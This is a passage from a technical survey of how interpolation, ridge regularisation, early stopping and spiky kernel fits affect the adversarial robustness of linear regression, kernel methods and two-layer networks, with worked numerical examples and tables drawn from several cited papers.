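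This is consistent with Hao and Zhang's result, even though the trend is the opposite. Ribeiro and Schön hold n at 200, so their curves fall, whereas Hao and Zhang let n grow. After division by √d, the latent model has 20 strong directions and many weak ones with a combined variance of about 1, much like the second row of the table. The rule nσ²/T gives a noise contribution to the squared length of about 200 × 0.1 = 20, or 0.2 in adversarial risk. This contribution grows with n but doesn't change as features are added.

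### Attacks that move every feature a little

An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to ε, and the damage it does depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖θ̂‖₁. Ribeiro and Schön found that, in the latent model with inputs divided by √d, the risk under this attack grew linearly with the number of features, while the standard risk and the Euclidean adversarial risk fell.

The minimum-norm fit spreads its weight over all d features, which makes ‖θ̂‖₁ close to √d‖θ̂‖₂. With isotropic features, ‖θ̂‖₂ falls like √(n/d), so ‖θ̂‖₁ stays at about √n however many features are added. Ribeiro and Schön's argument for this relies partly on a conjecture, supported by simulations but not proved, that the projection of θ* onto a random n-dimensional subspace has an average ℓ₁ norm of about 0.8√n‖θ*‖₂. The constant is plausible, since entries that behave like Gaussian draws would give √(2/π)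 ≈ 0.798. For n = 100 and ‖θ*‖₂² = σ² = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features cuts ‖θ̂‖₂ from 0.46 to 0.14, while ‖θ̂‖₁ stays between 11 and 12.

Whether the risk then grows depends on how the inputs are scaled. Rescaling them to keep their Euclidean length constant makes the sum of the coefficients grow like √d, while keeping their typical largest entry constant makes it grow only like √(log d). With the second scaling, the ℓ∞ risk in the latent model stayed roughly flat.

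A simpler example, which Ribeiro and Schön adapt from Tsipras and colleagues, shows the effect of scaling. The label y has variance 1, and each of d features equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d. A model with every coefficient equal to 1/√d averages out the noise and has a standard risk of 1/d. Its coefficients have Euclidean length 1 and absolute sum √d, so an ℓ∞ attack adds at least ε²d to the risk. The model has not fitted any label noise, so interpolation cannot be the cause of this vulnerability. The attack is also larger than it seems. A typical feature has size √(2/d), so with ε = 0.1 and more than 200 features, the adversary can change each feature by more than its typical size. Ribeiro and Schön find that the worst results usually come from this mismatch, in which the change to each feature is proportional to the Euclidean length of the whole input. They add that the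 mismatch is often hidden in influential examples.

An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε has Euclidean length up to ε√d. Against spread-out coefficients, it has about 0.8 times the effect of a Euclidean attack of that length, so much of the difference between the two attacks at the same radius comes from the longer perturbations that ℓ∞ allows. The type of attack can still drastically change how the interpolator compares with the true function. Suppose the features in the 10,000-direction example are the principal directions. For a Euclidean attack, the relevant quantity is the squared Euclidean norm of the coefficients, which is 101 for the interpolator and 1 for the true function. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the square of the sum of their absolute values, which is about 640,000 for the interpolator and 1 for the true function. Changing every feature by 0.001, a tenth of a weak feature's natural variation,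 can shift the interpolator's prediction by about 0.8 but the true function's by only 0.001.

A Euclidean penalty does not prevent this. With 100 samples from the latent model and inputs of constant Euclidean length, Ribeiro and Schön found that the absolute sum of the coefficients kept growing with d under ridge regression at every penalty strength they tried. The sum did not keep growing under the lasso, which penalises it directly, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks behaved much like the lasso.

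### When the true function is itself fragile

The true function has served as the yardstick so far, but it need not be the most robust linear model. For Gaussian inputs, Dohmatob and Scetbon use an exact formula for the adversarial risk under any norm:

R_std + ε²N² + 2√(2/π)·εN·√R_std.

They measure errors against noisy labels, but the formula also holds for errors against the true function, and it gives the cross term of 0.22 in the 10,000-direction example. The true function minimises R_std and the zero model minimises N, so the best model under attack lies between them. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that minimising R_std + ε²N² gives a model whose error under attack is within a constant factor of the best possible. For Euclidean attacks, this model is the true function with its coefficient along each direction i multiplied by sᵢ/(sᵢ + ε²), which is ridge shrinkage with penalty ε².

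How much this helps depends on the signal as well as the spectrum. Dohmatob and Scetbon study the case sᵢ = i^(−β) with β > 1 and θᵢ*² = i^(−δ). If δ exceeds 1, the true coefficients have finite length in infinite dimensions, and accurate models can also be robust. If δ is 1 or less, the length diverges, and small attacks can make the true function predict badly while a shrunken version still predicts well. With β = 2, δ = 0, 10,000 dimensions, ε = 0.01 and typical inputs of length about 1.3, the true function has an adversarial risk of 1, while the shrunken model's is between about 0.016 and 0.032. In their simulations with the same β and dimension, the adversarial risk of least squares approached that of the true function as the sample grew. The true function's risk was near the optimum for δ > 1 and far above it for δ ≤ 1. Hao and Zhang's two examples are almost at the boundary δ = 1,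 since their squared coefficients fall like 1/i with a logarithmic factor just large enough to keep the length finite.

The size of perturbation needed to do damage depends on the type of attack. With isotropic features and true coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the coefficient vector's Euclidean length stays below 1.3 in any dimension, but the sum of its absolute values grows like log d. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that an ℓ∞ attack of radius about 1/log d, far smaller than the largest entry of a typical input, then raises the true function's adversarial risk by a constant amount, although the best achievable adversarial risk tends to zero if the label noise does.

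These results describe the best possible linear models and don't cover how to learn them from data. Dohmatob and Scetbon leave open what further effect overfitting has. Their earlier paper, *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023), shows that gradient descent run to convergence can produce a model whose adversarial risk is arbitrarily far from the best possible. For Euclidean attacks, stopping early gets within a constant factor of the optimum. For some other attack norms, no stopping time gives a robust model.

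## Does interpolation hurt robustness when the labels have no noise?

When the training labels have no noise, the minimum-norm interpolator's coefficient vector is never longer than the true one. Donhauser and colleagues prove that the interpolator can still have a higher adversarial risk than a ridge model that fits the training data only approximately.

In their regression model, the d features are independent standard Gaussian variables, the true coefficient vector θ* has length 1, and each label equals xᵀθ*. Both n and d grow while d/n tends to a constant γ. The adversary may use only consistent perturbations, meaning those perpendicular to θ*, with Euclidean length at most ε.

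### Error along the true vector and perpendicular to it

The fitted vector θ̂ has a part along θ* and a part perpendicular to it. Let A be the squared distance between θ* and the part along it, and B the squared length of the perpendicular part. Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the standard risk is A + B. A consistent attack can exploit only the perpendicular part, so the earlier formula for Gaussian inputs, with √B in place of the norm of θ̂, gives the adversarial risk

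A + (1 + ε²)B + ε√(8B(A + B)/π).

Theorem 3.1 of Donhauser and colleagues gives the limits of both errors for ridge regression. They use a function from random matrix theory, but their result reduces to one closed-form expression:

a(λ) = [γ − 1 − λ + √((γ − 1 − λ)² + 4γλ)]/(2γ).

In the limit, A equals a², and the standard risk A + B equals a − λa′ + σ²γa′, where a′ is the derivative of a with respect to λ. The last term comes from label noise, so it is zero here. Letting λ go to zero gives the interpolator, for which a = 1 − 1/γ and B = (γ − 1)/γ².

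Without noise, the derivative of the standard risk is zero at λ = 0, so a small penalty raises the standard risk only by an amount of order λ². The same penalty lowers B by about 2λ/γ² and raises A by about as much. Under attack, the decrease in B lowers the risk by more than the increase in A raises it, so for every γ above 1 and every positive ε, some positive penalty gives a lower adversarial risk than exact fitting.

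Donhauser and colleagues explain the gain by saying that, for large γ, the perpendicular error falls faster than the error along θ* rises. This is true of the lengths √A and √B when γ exceeds 2 and the penalty is small. But the standard risk is determined by the squares, A and B, and A always rises by more than B falls. Ridge improves robustness only because the attack puts extra weight on B.

### An example with twice as many features as samples

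With γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, the theorem gives these values:

| λ | A | B | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 0.4 | 0.387 | 0.155 | 0.541 | 0.751 |
| 0.7 | 0.451 | 0.124 | 0.575 | 0.765 |

The best penalty is close to 0.2. Compared with the interpolator, it raises the standard risk by 0.017 but lowers the extra risk from the attack by 0.037.

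Without noise, the net gain from regularising is under 3 per cent. With σ² = 0.2, the value that Donhauser and colleagues use in their noisy simulations, the best ridge model has 24 per cent lower adversarial risk than the interpolator (0.86 against 1.13). So even in their model, noise is a much stronger reason to regularise than the effect they discovered.

They also find that the best penalty grows with γ. With eight features per sample, the interpolator has an adversarial risk of 1.09, worse than the risk of 1 for a model that always predicts zero. The best ridge model has a penalty of roughly 60, which shrinks its predictions almost to zero and lowers its adversarial risk to about 0.999.

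### Two meanings of robust

This result is compatible with Hao and Zhang's remark that a noiseless interpolator is robust because it is a projection of θ*. Hao and Zhang ask whether the adversarial risk stays bounded, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether another model has a lower one. At γ = 2, the interpolator's squared length is 0.5, half that of the true function, but ridge regression still has a lower adversarial risk.

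The restriction to consistent perturbations doesn't cause the disagreement. If the adversary may move inputs in any direction, as in Hao and Zhang's definition, the interpolator has a higher adversarial risk in the example (0.90) than ridge with λ = 0.2 (0.86).

Hao and Zhang call the adversarial effect in Donhauser and colleagues' work mild. The formula supports this description because, without noise, B is (γ − 1)/γ², which is at most one quarter. By contrast, the squared length of the coefficient vector can grow without bound under benign overfitting of noisy labels.

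The word "interpolation" in the paper's title also needs a qualification, because with exact labels θ* is itself an interpolator, and its adversarial risk under consistent attacks is zero. The harm comes from choosing the shortest exact fit. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) makes a related objection that this result and Hao and Zhang's both concern specific interpolators and leave open whether others are more robust. For instance, if θ* has only a few nonzero entries, classical results on compressed sensing show that the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can recover it exactly. If nothing is known about θ*, however, no method can identify it from fewer samples than features.

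### Unequal variances and the choice of penalty

Donhauser and colleagues note that their proof extends to other covariance matrices. The advantage of ridge regression need not extend with it, as the earlier example with 100 samples, one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones shows. If the labels are exact, the same approximations as before give an error along θ* of

√A = (1 + nλ)/(101 + nλ), and a perpendicular length of √B = 10/(101 + nλ).

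Raising nλ from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the error along θ* but shortens the perpendicular part by only 1 per cent. At ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk under consistent attacks rises from about 0.00035 to 0.0008. In this approximation, no positive penalty helps at any attack radius below about 8, which is more than five times the length of a typical input. The weak directions already act as a sufficient ridge penalty, so extra shrinkage mostly removes signal.

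Work on standard risk suggests the same. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) shows that when the signal lies mainly in high-variance directions and features outnumber samples, shrinkage only increases the bias, the part of the error that remains without label noise. The isotropic model is therefore a favourable setting for Donhauser and colleagues' conclusion, and exact fitting isn't benign in that model anyway.

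Robustness to shifted test data does not always favour a positive penalty either. Donhauser and colleagues show that the adversarial risk under consistent attacks is an upper bound on the risk when the mean of the test inputs moves by up to ε perpendicular to θ*, so lowering the adversarial risk gives a better guarantee against such shifts. But *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that if the covariance of the test inputs changes instead, the best penalty can be negative, even with isotropic training inputs.

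Donhauser and colleagues choose the penalty λ that minimises the true adversarial risk. Computing that risk requires knowing θ*, so they suggest cross-validation as a substitute. But ordinary cross-validation estimates the standard risk, which is lowest at λ = 0 when the labels are exact and the inputs are isotropic, so it would select the interpolator.

One can instead average (|y − xᵀθ̂| + ε‖θ̂‖)² over held-out examples, which measures the risk under unrestricted attacks and does not require θ*. In the γ = 2 example, this criterion selects a penalty of about 0.55. The adversarial risk under consistent attacks is then about 0.758, so the method achieves roughly two fifths of the possible gain. Measuring the right risk matters more here than choosing the penalty precisely, because every penalty up to about 0.7 beats the interpolator.

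Wider models do not remove this problem, although they do in a related setting. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) studies regression on random nonlinear features when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs. As the number of features grows, the penalties tuned on the original and shifted distributions become nearly equal. In Donhauser and colleagues' model, the best penalties for standard and robust risk move apart, because the best penalty for standard risk stays at zero.

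### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbation of each training input. In linear regression, if the attack can use any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, adversarial training rules out interpolation because the loss on an example is (|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)², which cannot be zero unless θ is zero. A classifier only has to put each perturbed training input on the correct side of its boundary, and it can do this for all of them if it has enough features.

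Donhauser and colleagues therefore study adversarially trained logistic regression, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and the true vector θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), so that the label is the sign of the first feature. The adversary can change every feature by up to ε. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀθ + ε‖θ‖₁)) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. As λ goes to zero, the direction of the solution tends to that of the robust max-margin classifier, the shortest θ for which yᵢxᵢᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁ ≥ 1 holds for every i.

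In simulations with n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, lowering λ far beyond the point where the classifier fits every perturbed training input raised both the standard and the adversarial risk. Training perturbations can introduce noise, because at this radius they can push about 8 per cent of the inputs across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent training perturbations, which do not change the first feature. The adversarial risks were similar, and regularisation still helped.

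Their Theorem 4.1 gives the limits of both risks when d/n tends to γ and ε shrinks like 1/√d, which keeps the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation fixed. The limits depend on an optimisation problem in a few scalar variables, which they solve numerically. At ε = 0.05, a penalty of λ = 1 gives lower risks than the robust max-margin classifier, and simulations follow the predicted curves. This numerical comparison covers only chosen settings, so it is weaker evidence than the regression formula, which implies that for every γ above 1, some penalty helps.

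Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps by making the classifier sparser. When λ is large, the coefficients are small and the loss is almost linear in them. Under consistent training perturbations, the direction of the solution can then be found by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the training set and moving every coordinate except the first towards zero by ε, or setting it to zero if its absolute value is less than ε. In their simulation, the first coordinate of the average is about 0.8, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The threshold, ε = 0.1, is more than three standard deviations, so only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant coefficients are nonzero.

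The robust max-margin classifier, by contrast, must give every training input a margin, including those whose first feature is close to zero. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, it has to add a little of each difficult input to its coefficients. This spreads weight over thousands of irrelevant features, which an adversary can shift together. In the simulations, the adversarial risk closely follows the ratio of ‖θ‖₁ to ‖θ‖₂, which supports the conjecture.

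Wrong training labels can even improve robustness in this setting. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough labels that no classifier could still fit every perturbed input, the unregularised model's adversarial risk was lower than with clean labels. They don't recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always gave a lower risk.

The benefit of ridge regularisation depends on the attack and the training method. It barely helped when training used Euclidean perturbations of radius 0.5. A Euclidean attack subtracts ε‖θ‖₂ from every margin, so the robust max-margin classifier has the same direction as the ordinary one and is no sparser. Under ordinary training, the adversarial risk for attacks on every feature with ε = 0.1 was at its maximum whenever d exceeded n, and even the best ridge penalty did not reduce it.

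### Why early stopping acts like ridge

Stopping gradient descent early also avoids an exact fit. For squared loss, suppose the training inputs have sample variance v along some direction. By time t, gradient descent from zero with very small steps has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tv) of the interpolator's coefficient in that direction. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction v/(v + λ). With λ = 1/t, both fractions are close to 1 where v is much larger than 1/t and close to 0 where v is much smaller, so both methods learn the high-variance directions and suppress the low-variance ones.

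Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, under Euclidean attacks, gradient descent stopped at time t has the same adversarial risk, up to a constant factor, as ridge regression with a penalty proportional to 1/t. For isotropic inputs, the best stopping time gives the lowest adversarial risk of any linear model. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and allows attacks along θ*, so it explains why early stopping resembles ridge but doesn't show how much interpolation hurts robustness in a finite sample.

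In the simulation with eight features per sample, Donhauser and colleagues found that early stopping also improved the adversarially trained classifier's standard and adversarial risks, but they left a proof to future work. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare early stopping with adding a penalty for general smooth convex losses. When each stopping time is paired with a suitable penalty, the ratio of the two solutions' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the adversarial loss above, because the term ‖θ‖₁ makes that loss non-smooth. Solutions 45 degrees apart could also differ greatly in robustness.

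Wu and colleagues find a clearer advantage for early stopping in ordinary logistic regression with noisy labels. For a broad class of problems, early-stopped gradient descent needs polynomially many samples to get close to the lowest possible classification error, while any interpolator needs exponentially many. Their stopping time depends on the true coefficients, so the guarantee applies to ideal tuning, like Donhauser and colleagues' choice of λ.

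### A test on cleaned images

Donhauser and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks, using images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, a standard dataset. They first trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units on the full training data and discarded every image that any of these networks took more than 100 epochs (passes through the data) to fit. They then trained new one-layer networks on 2,000 of the remaining images and attacked each test image with a ten-step search for the worst change to its pixels. The networks were more accurate under attack at their best point during training than at convergence.

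This agrees with the linear results, but the comparison favours early stopping because it compares the best robust test accuracy during training with the final one. Accuracy fluctuates during training, and its highest value can never be lower than its last. Cleaning may also have left some examples that act like noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that in an adversarially trained image network, ResNet-18, a set of hard images reduced robust test accuracy in the same way whether their labels were correct or replaced at random.

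## What do kernel interpolators do with noise, and what does it cost under attack?

A kernel interpolator fits the noise in each label, which shifts its predictions near that label's training input. Its standard risk depends on how far this effect extends. In one dimension, a very wide Laplace kernel joins neighbouring training points by nearly straight lines. At a fraction t of the way from one point to the next, their label noises ξ₁ and ξ₂ contribute (1 − t)ξ₁ + tξ₂ to the prediction. The variance of this contribution, σ²((1 − t)² + t²), averages 2σ²/3 over the gap. Adding data brings the points closer together but doesn't change this average.

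### Ordinary kernels in a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) prove in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that choosing a different width doesn't solve the problem. They assume inputs spread over a unit ball of odd dimension d, a smooth true function that is not zero everywhere, and noise of ±1. With probability close to 1, the standard risk of the Laplace interpolator stays above a positive constant independent of n. The bound holds for all widths at once, so it covers a width chosen after looking at the data.

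The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. Neighbouring training inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the fit can't change quickly, so part of its error of exactly 1 at each training input persists throughout a surrounding ball of radius about n^(−1/d). There are about n balls, each filling about 1/n of the space, so the total error doesn't shrink as n grows. If the kernel is much narrower, the fit falls back towards zero between training inputs and misses part of the true function.

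Buchholz (2022) proved a similar result for kernels whose function spaces are Sobolev spaces, which measure smoothness by the size of derivatives. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) extends it to models that fit the noise only partly. Its first theorem shows that a function has a standard risk of at least a constant times σ² if its training error is below σ² by a constant fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. Kernel ridge regression and kernel gradient descent always meet the norm condition, so stopping slightly before an exact fit does not help.

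A second theorem gives an explicit threshold on the ridge penalty λ for kernels on a sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. If the function space has smoothness s, the expected standard risk stays above a constant times σ² whenever λ is below a constant times n^(−2s/d). The theorem also applies to the neural tangent kernels of standard networks with the ReLU activation max(0, z), so very wide networks that behave like these kernels also overfit harmfully if the dimension is fixed.

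### A smooth kernel plus a narrow one

The norm condition suggests a remedy, which is to let the fit have much larger derivatives. Haas and colleagues do this with the kernel

k(x, z) = k̃(x, z) + ρ·exp(−‖x − z‖/γ),

where k̃ is an ordinary smooth kernel, ρ is a weight and γ is a small width. Let K̃ be the matrix of k̃ between training inputs. The matrix of the narrow kernel has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries vanish as γ shrinks, so it tends to the identity. The weights of the interpolator therefore tend to

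α = (K̃ + ρI)⁻¹y,

which are the weights of kernel ridge regression with k̃ and penalty λ = ρ/n. Write g for that ridge fit. At the training inputs its values are K̃α = y − ρα, so ραᵢ equals the ridge residual rᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ). The interpolator is therefore approximately

f(x) = g(x) + Σ rᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/γ).

The kernel interpolator follows the ridge fit almost everywhere and adds a spike at each training input, just large enough to reach the label. In the linear model, the weak directions likewise acted as a ridge penalty and absorbed the noise.

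Haas and colleagues' Theorem 8 gives conditions on the width and the weight under which the standard risk tends to zero. For inputs with bounded density, the width must satisfy

γ ≤ n^(−(2+a)/d) / ((9/4 + a/2) ln n)

for some a > 0. Among n random inputs the closest pair is about n^(−2/d) apart, so this keeps even those two spikes separate. The proof can then bound every off-diagonal entry of the narrow kernel's matrix and show that its eigenvalues are all close to 1.

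The table shows the approximate limits for 1,000 samples, with *a* close to zero. The last column gives the slope beside a spike of height 1.

| Dimension d | Typical spacing n^(−1/d) | Largest width γ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00006 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 62 |

The theorem requires the weight ρ to satisfy ρ → 0 and nρ⁴ → ∞. The proof takes these conditions from an older theorem on ridge regression in which n multiplies the penalty, so they should apply to λ = ρ/n. As stated, they allow some weights that are far too small. For a Laplace kernel on a sphere of dimension five or more, they include values of ρ for which the paper's own lower bound keeps the expected risk of the ridge fit away from zero. If the conditions apply to λ instead, ρ can grow with n.

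If the weight is well chosen, the interpolator learns as fast as the best ridge fit, and for sufficiently smooth true functions no method learns faster, up to logarithmic factors. But the kernel has to change with n. With ρ and γ fixed, a sum of two Laplace kernels has the same function space as one Laplace kernel, so the earlier lower bounds apply. Haas and colleagues know of no rigorous proof that a single fixed kernel can overfit benignly in fixed dimension. Tomasi, Anthoine and Kadri (2025), in *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels*, get the spikes without a shrinking width, by using quantum measurements of a whole system of qubits. The resulting kernel matrix approaches the identity as the system grows.

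### A ripple in the activation function

A theorem of Simon and colleagues (2022) lets Haas and colleagues build the narrow kernel into a neural network. It shows that many kernels on the sphere are the tangent kernel of a two-layer network with a suitable activation function. For the narrow part, they found that this function is close to a fast, shallow sine wave, so they trained networks with the activation

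ReLU(z) + √γ·sin(√(2/γ)·z + π/4), with γ = 1/5000.

Here γ is the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. The wave has an amplitude of only 0.014, but its slope ranges from −1.4 to 1.4, and making γ smaller doesn't narrow that range. The tangent kernel depends on the activation's slope as well as its value, so a wave with such a small amplitude can still change the kernel substantially.

Their main experiment used 15 training points on a circle of radius 1. The label was the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.25. Two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units fitted all the labels. The ordinary ReLU network's test error rose well above the optimum, while the network with the sine ripple came close to it. Deleting the ripple after training left a smooth curve near the true function, which confirms that the ripple had fitted the noise. Haas and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept. It is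 still an open question how to design such activations for more complex networks and data.

### Averages with singular weights

A much older method also produces spikes. It predicts a weighted average of nearby labels, and gives training input i the weight

wᵢ(x) = (‖x − xᵢ‖/h)^(−a) if xᵢ is within h of x, and zero otherwise.

As x approaches xᵢ, this weight tends to infinity and the average tends to yᵢ. Let N be the total weight of the other training inputs and ȳ the weighted average of their labels. The prediction is then

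ȳ + (yᵢ − ȳ)·wᵢ/(wᵢ + N),

a local average plus a spike as high as the residual. The spike falls to half its height at a distance of hN^(−1/a). With a = 0.5, h = 0.1 and N = 50, that distance is 0.00004.

In *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022) trace the idea to Shepard's 1968 method, which became popular in image processing. Devroye and colleagues showed in 1998 that the version with a = d has vanishing standard risk, but h cancels out of that version, so it can't be tuned. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov restricted a to below d/2, which makes the squared weights integrable, and proved that the interpolator then learns at the best possible rate if the true function is not too smooth. Chhor and colleagues replace the local average with a local polynomial and obtain the best rate at any degree of smoothness. They also construct an interpolator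 that works without the smoothness being specified in advance.

In one simulation, an interpolator fitted x³ − x from 80 labels with noise of variance 0.5. Its mean squared error was 0.037, against 0.013 for a local polynomial with ordinary weights. Removing the interpolator's spikes with a running median lowered its error to 0.013 as well.

Chhor and colleagues say the good squared error is unsurprising, because you can always turn an accurate fit into an interpolator by adding extremely thin spikes by hand. Their method adds the spikes automatically, and the result looks poor on a plot even when its squared error is low. They expect interpolating models in deep learning to have the same drawback, but it is harder to see there because nobody can plot the fitted function.

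### What the spikes give an attacker

Both papers analyse only expected squared error, so the estimates below come from the shape of the fitted functions, not from a theorem on adversarial risk. Chhor and colleagues bound the expected error at every fixed input as well as the average over inputs, but an adversary chooses the perturbed input after training and can put it on a spike.

Next to training input xᵢ, the spiky-smooth fit has a slope of about |rᵢ|/γ. An adversary who moves a test input onto xᵢ makes the model predict yᵢ, including all the noise in that label. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are drawn uniformly at random from a unit square, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and γ is 0.00006. The spikes add only about 0.000006 to the standard risk. The nearest training input is on average about 0.016 from a test input, and about eight are within an attack radius of 0.05. The adversary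 can pick the one with the largest error, which makes the adversarial risk roughly 3 if the true function changes little over that distance.

The shift in the prediction here cannot exceed the height of a spike by much, whereas a linear model with the same slope of 16,000 would shift its prediction by 800 under the same attack. More data put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, but with Gaussian noise the largest squared error grows only like 2σ² times the logarithm of their number, and with bounded noise it stops growing. In the linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, the damage grew like nσ²/T.

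Any interpolator predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, so the same attack works against an ordinary Laplace fit. Peng and Yang's minimax analysis also covers interpolators in general. Spiky fits differ in that their standard risk does not reveal the vulnerability. Their spikes are also easy to remove without reducing accuracy, as in the ridge fit g, the network without its sine term and the output of the running median.

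The attack works only if a training input is within reach of the perturbation. With 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, the typical spacing is already about 0.5, and in hundreds of dimensions a small perturbation almost never reaches a training input.

### Two-layer networks in high dimension

In high dimension, ordinary kernels behave like spiky-smooth ones. For example, if inputs have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2) is close to (1 + xᵀz)/e for any two different inputs. On the diagonal of the kernel matrix, that formula would give 2/e, or 0.74, but the true value is 1. The matrix is therefore close to that of a linear kernel plus 0.26 times the identity, and this added term acts as a ridge penalty. Rakhlin and Zhai describe an analysis in which Liang and Rakhlin attribute good predictions by kernel interpolators to this kind of hidden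 regularisation when the dimension is comparable to the sample size.

An adversary with a small radius cannot move a test input all the way to a training input here, but it can move it slightly towards many of them at once, as in linear regression. Hao and Zhang prove that this works against wide two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime the parameters stay close to their random starting values, and the proof replaces the network with its first-order expansion around those values. Gradient descent then converges to the exact fit that changes the parameters least.

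The setup assumes that some parameter vector within a constant distance D of the starting one gives the true function, and that the noise variance σ² is constant. Let m be the number of hidden units, V the total variance of the inputs and T, as before, the variance beyond the first k directions. Hao and Zhang's Theorem 3 shows that, with high probability and up to constant factors, the standard risk is at most

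D²·√(V/(d√n)) + σ²(n^(−1/8) + k/n + n·Σ sᵢ²/V²), summed over i > k,

and the adversarial risk is at least

ε²σ²·nT/V².

Under their conditions the first bound tends to zero and the second to infinity.

The second bound has the form of the earlier ridge formula, nσ²T/(T + nλ)², with a hidden penalty proportional to V. This penalty can be found with a calculation like the one for the Gaussian kernel. For nearly perpendicular inputs of similar length, the tangent kernel matrix is approximately (XXᵀ + 0.68V·I)/(2d), apart from a constant added to every entry. The identity term comes from the bend in the ReLU function and acts as the penalty, so the network behaves like linear ridge regression.

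The theorem's conditions are narrow. They require d to grow faster than n, m faster than d², V^(4/3) faster than n, and nT faster than V². Since T is at most V, the total variance V has to lie between n^(3/4) and n. The lower bound on adversarial risk therefore grows more slowly than n^(1/4). In Hao and Zhang's example, with n² input dimensions and eⁿ hidden units, it grows like n^(1/5), so increasing the bound tenfold requires 100,000 times as much data. The upper bound on standard risk also shrinks slowly, since its n^(−1/8) term is still 0.18 at a million samples. The number of hidden units appears in neither bound. Robustness laws for random-feature models separately describe the effect of the number of parameters.

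The conditions also leave the network almost nothing to learn. At a typical input, the squared length of the network's gradient with respect to its parameters is about V/d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true function therefore differs from the untrained network by at most about D²V/d in squared error, which tends to zero because d grows faster than V. The untrained network is already accurate in the limit, and its slope at a typical input is only about 0.7. Theorem 3 proves that fitting noise can make an accurate network fragile, but in a setting where the network didn't need training to be accurate.

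## Can any interpolator of noisy data be robust?

An adversary who moves a test input onto a training input makes the model predict that training point's noisy label. This attack works against any interpolator, not only spiky kernel fits. Peng and Yang use it to derive a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every interpolator in regression. Other work, on how many parameters smooth interpolation requires, bounds the Lipschitz constant instead.

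Peng and Yang assume that inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ with a density between two positive constants, so data eventually fill every part of the cube. Each label is f*(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The adversary may move a test input in any direction, as in Hao and Zhang's definition. Peng and Yang consider exact fits and also every function that comes within a tolerance t of each training label.

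### Recovering the noise

To prove the bound, suppose that f* is zero everywhere. Every label is then pure noise, yᵢ = ξᵢ, and a function within t of it must have absolute value at least |ξᵢ| − t at xᵢ. For each test input x, the adversary picks the training input within reach that has the largest noise. Apart from a constant that depends on the density, the adversarial risk is therefore at least the average over x of

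E max (|ξᵢ| − t)₊², over all i with xᵢ within ε of x.

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the maximum is also zero if no training input is within reach. The argument doesn't depend on how the function behaves between training inputs or on the algorithm that produced it.

A model that doesn't have to fit the labels exactly can do better. For true functions with smoothness β ≥ 1 (roughly, β bounded derivatives), its lowest worst-case adversarial risk is of order ε² + n^(−2β/(2β+d)). The first term comes from the change in the true function over a distance ε, and the second is the usual error from learning from n samples. An interpolator's risk has the noise term in addition to these two.

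Peng and Yang also show that an interpolator can achieve this total. They take an accurate estimator and change it only at the training inputs, or in tiny neighbourhoods of them, just enough to bring it within t of each label. So fits with sufficiently narrow spikes are, up to constant factors, as robust as any interpolator can be in this setting.

For exact fits, and for tolerances up to a constant multiple of σ, the cost depends on nεᵈ, which is proportional to the average number of training inputs within reach:

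- While nεᵈ is small, the extra cost is of order nεᵈ, because that is roughly the chance that any training input is within reach.
- Once ε reaches about n^(−1/d), most test inputs have a training input within reach, and the risk no longer tends to zero.
- When nεᵈ exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows like log(nεᵈ). With enough data, the interpolator then does worse than a model that always predicts zero, whose risk stays bounded.

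For d = 2, β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, an attack starts to slow the convergence of the best unconstrained estimator at a radius of about n^(−1/4) = 0.1, and that of an exact fit at about n^(−3/4) = 0.001.

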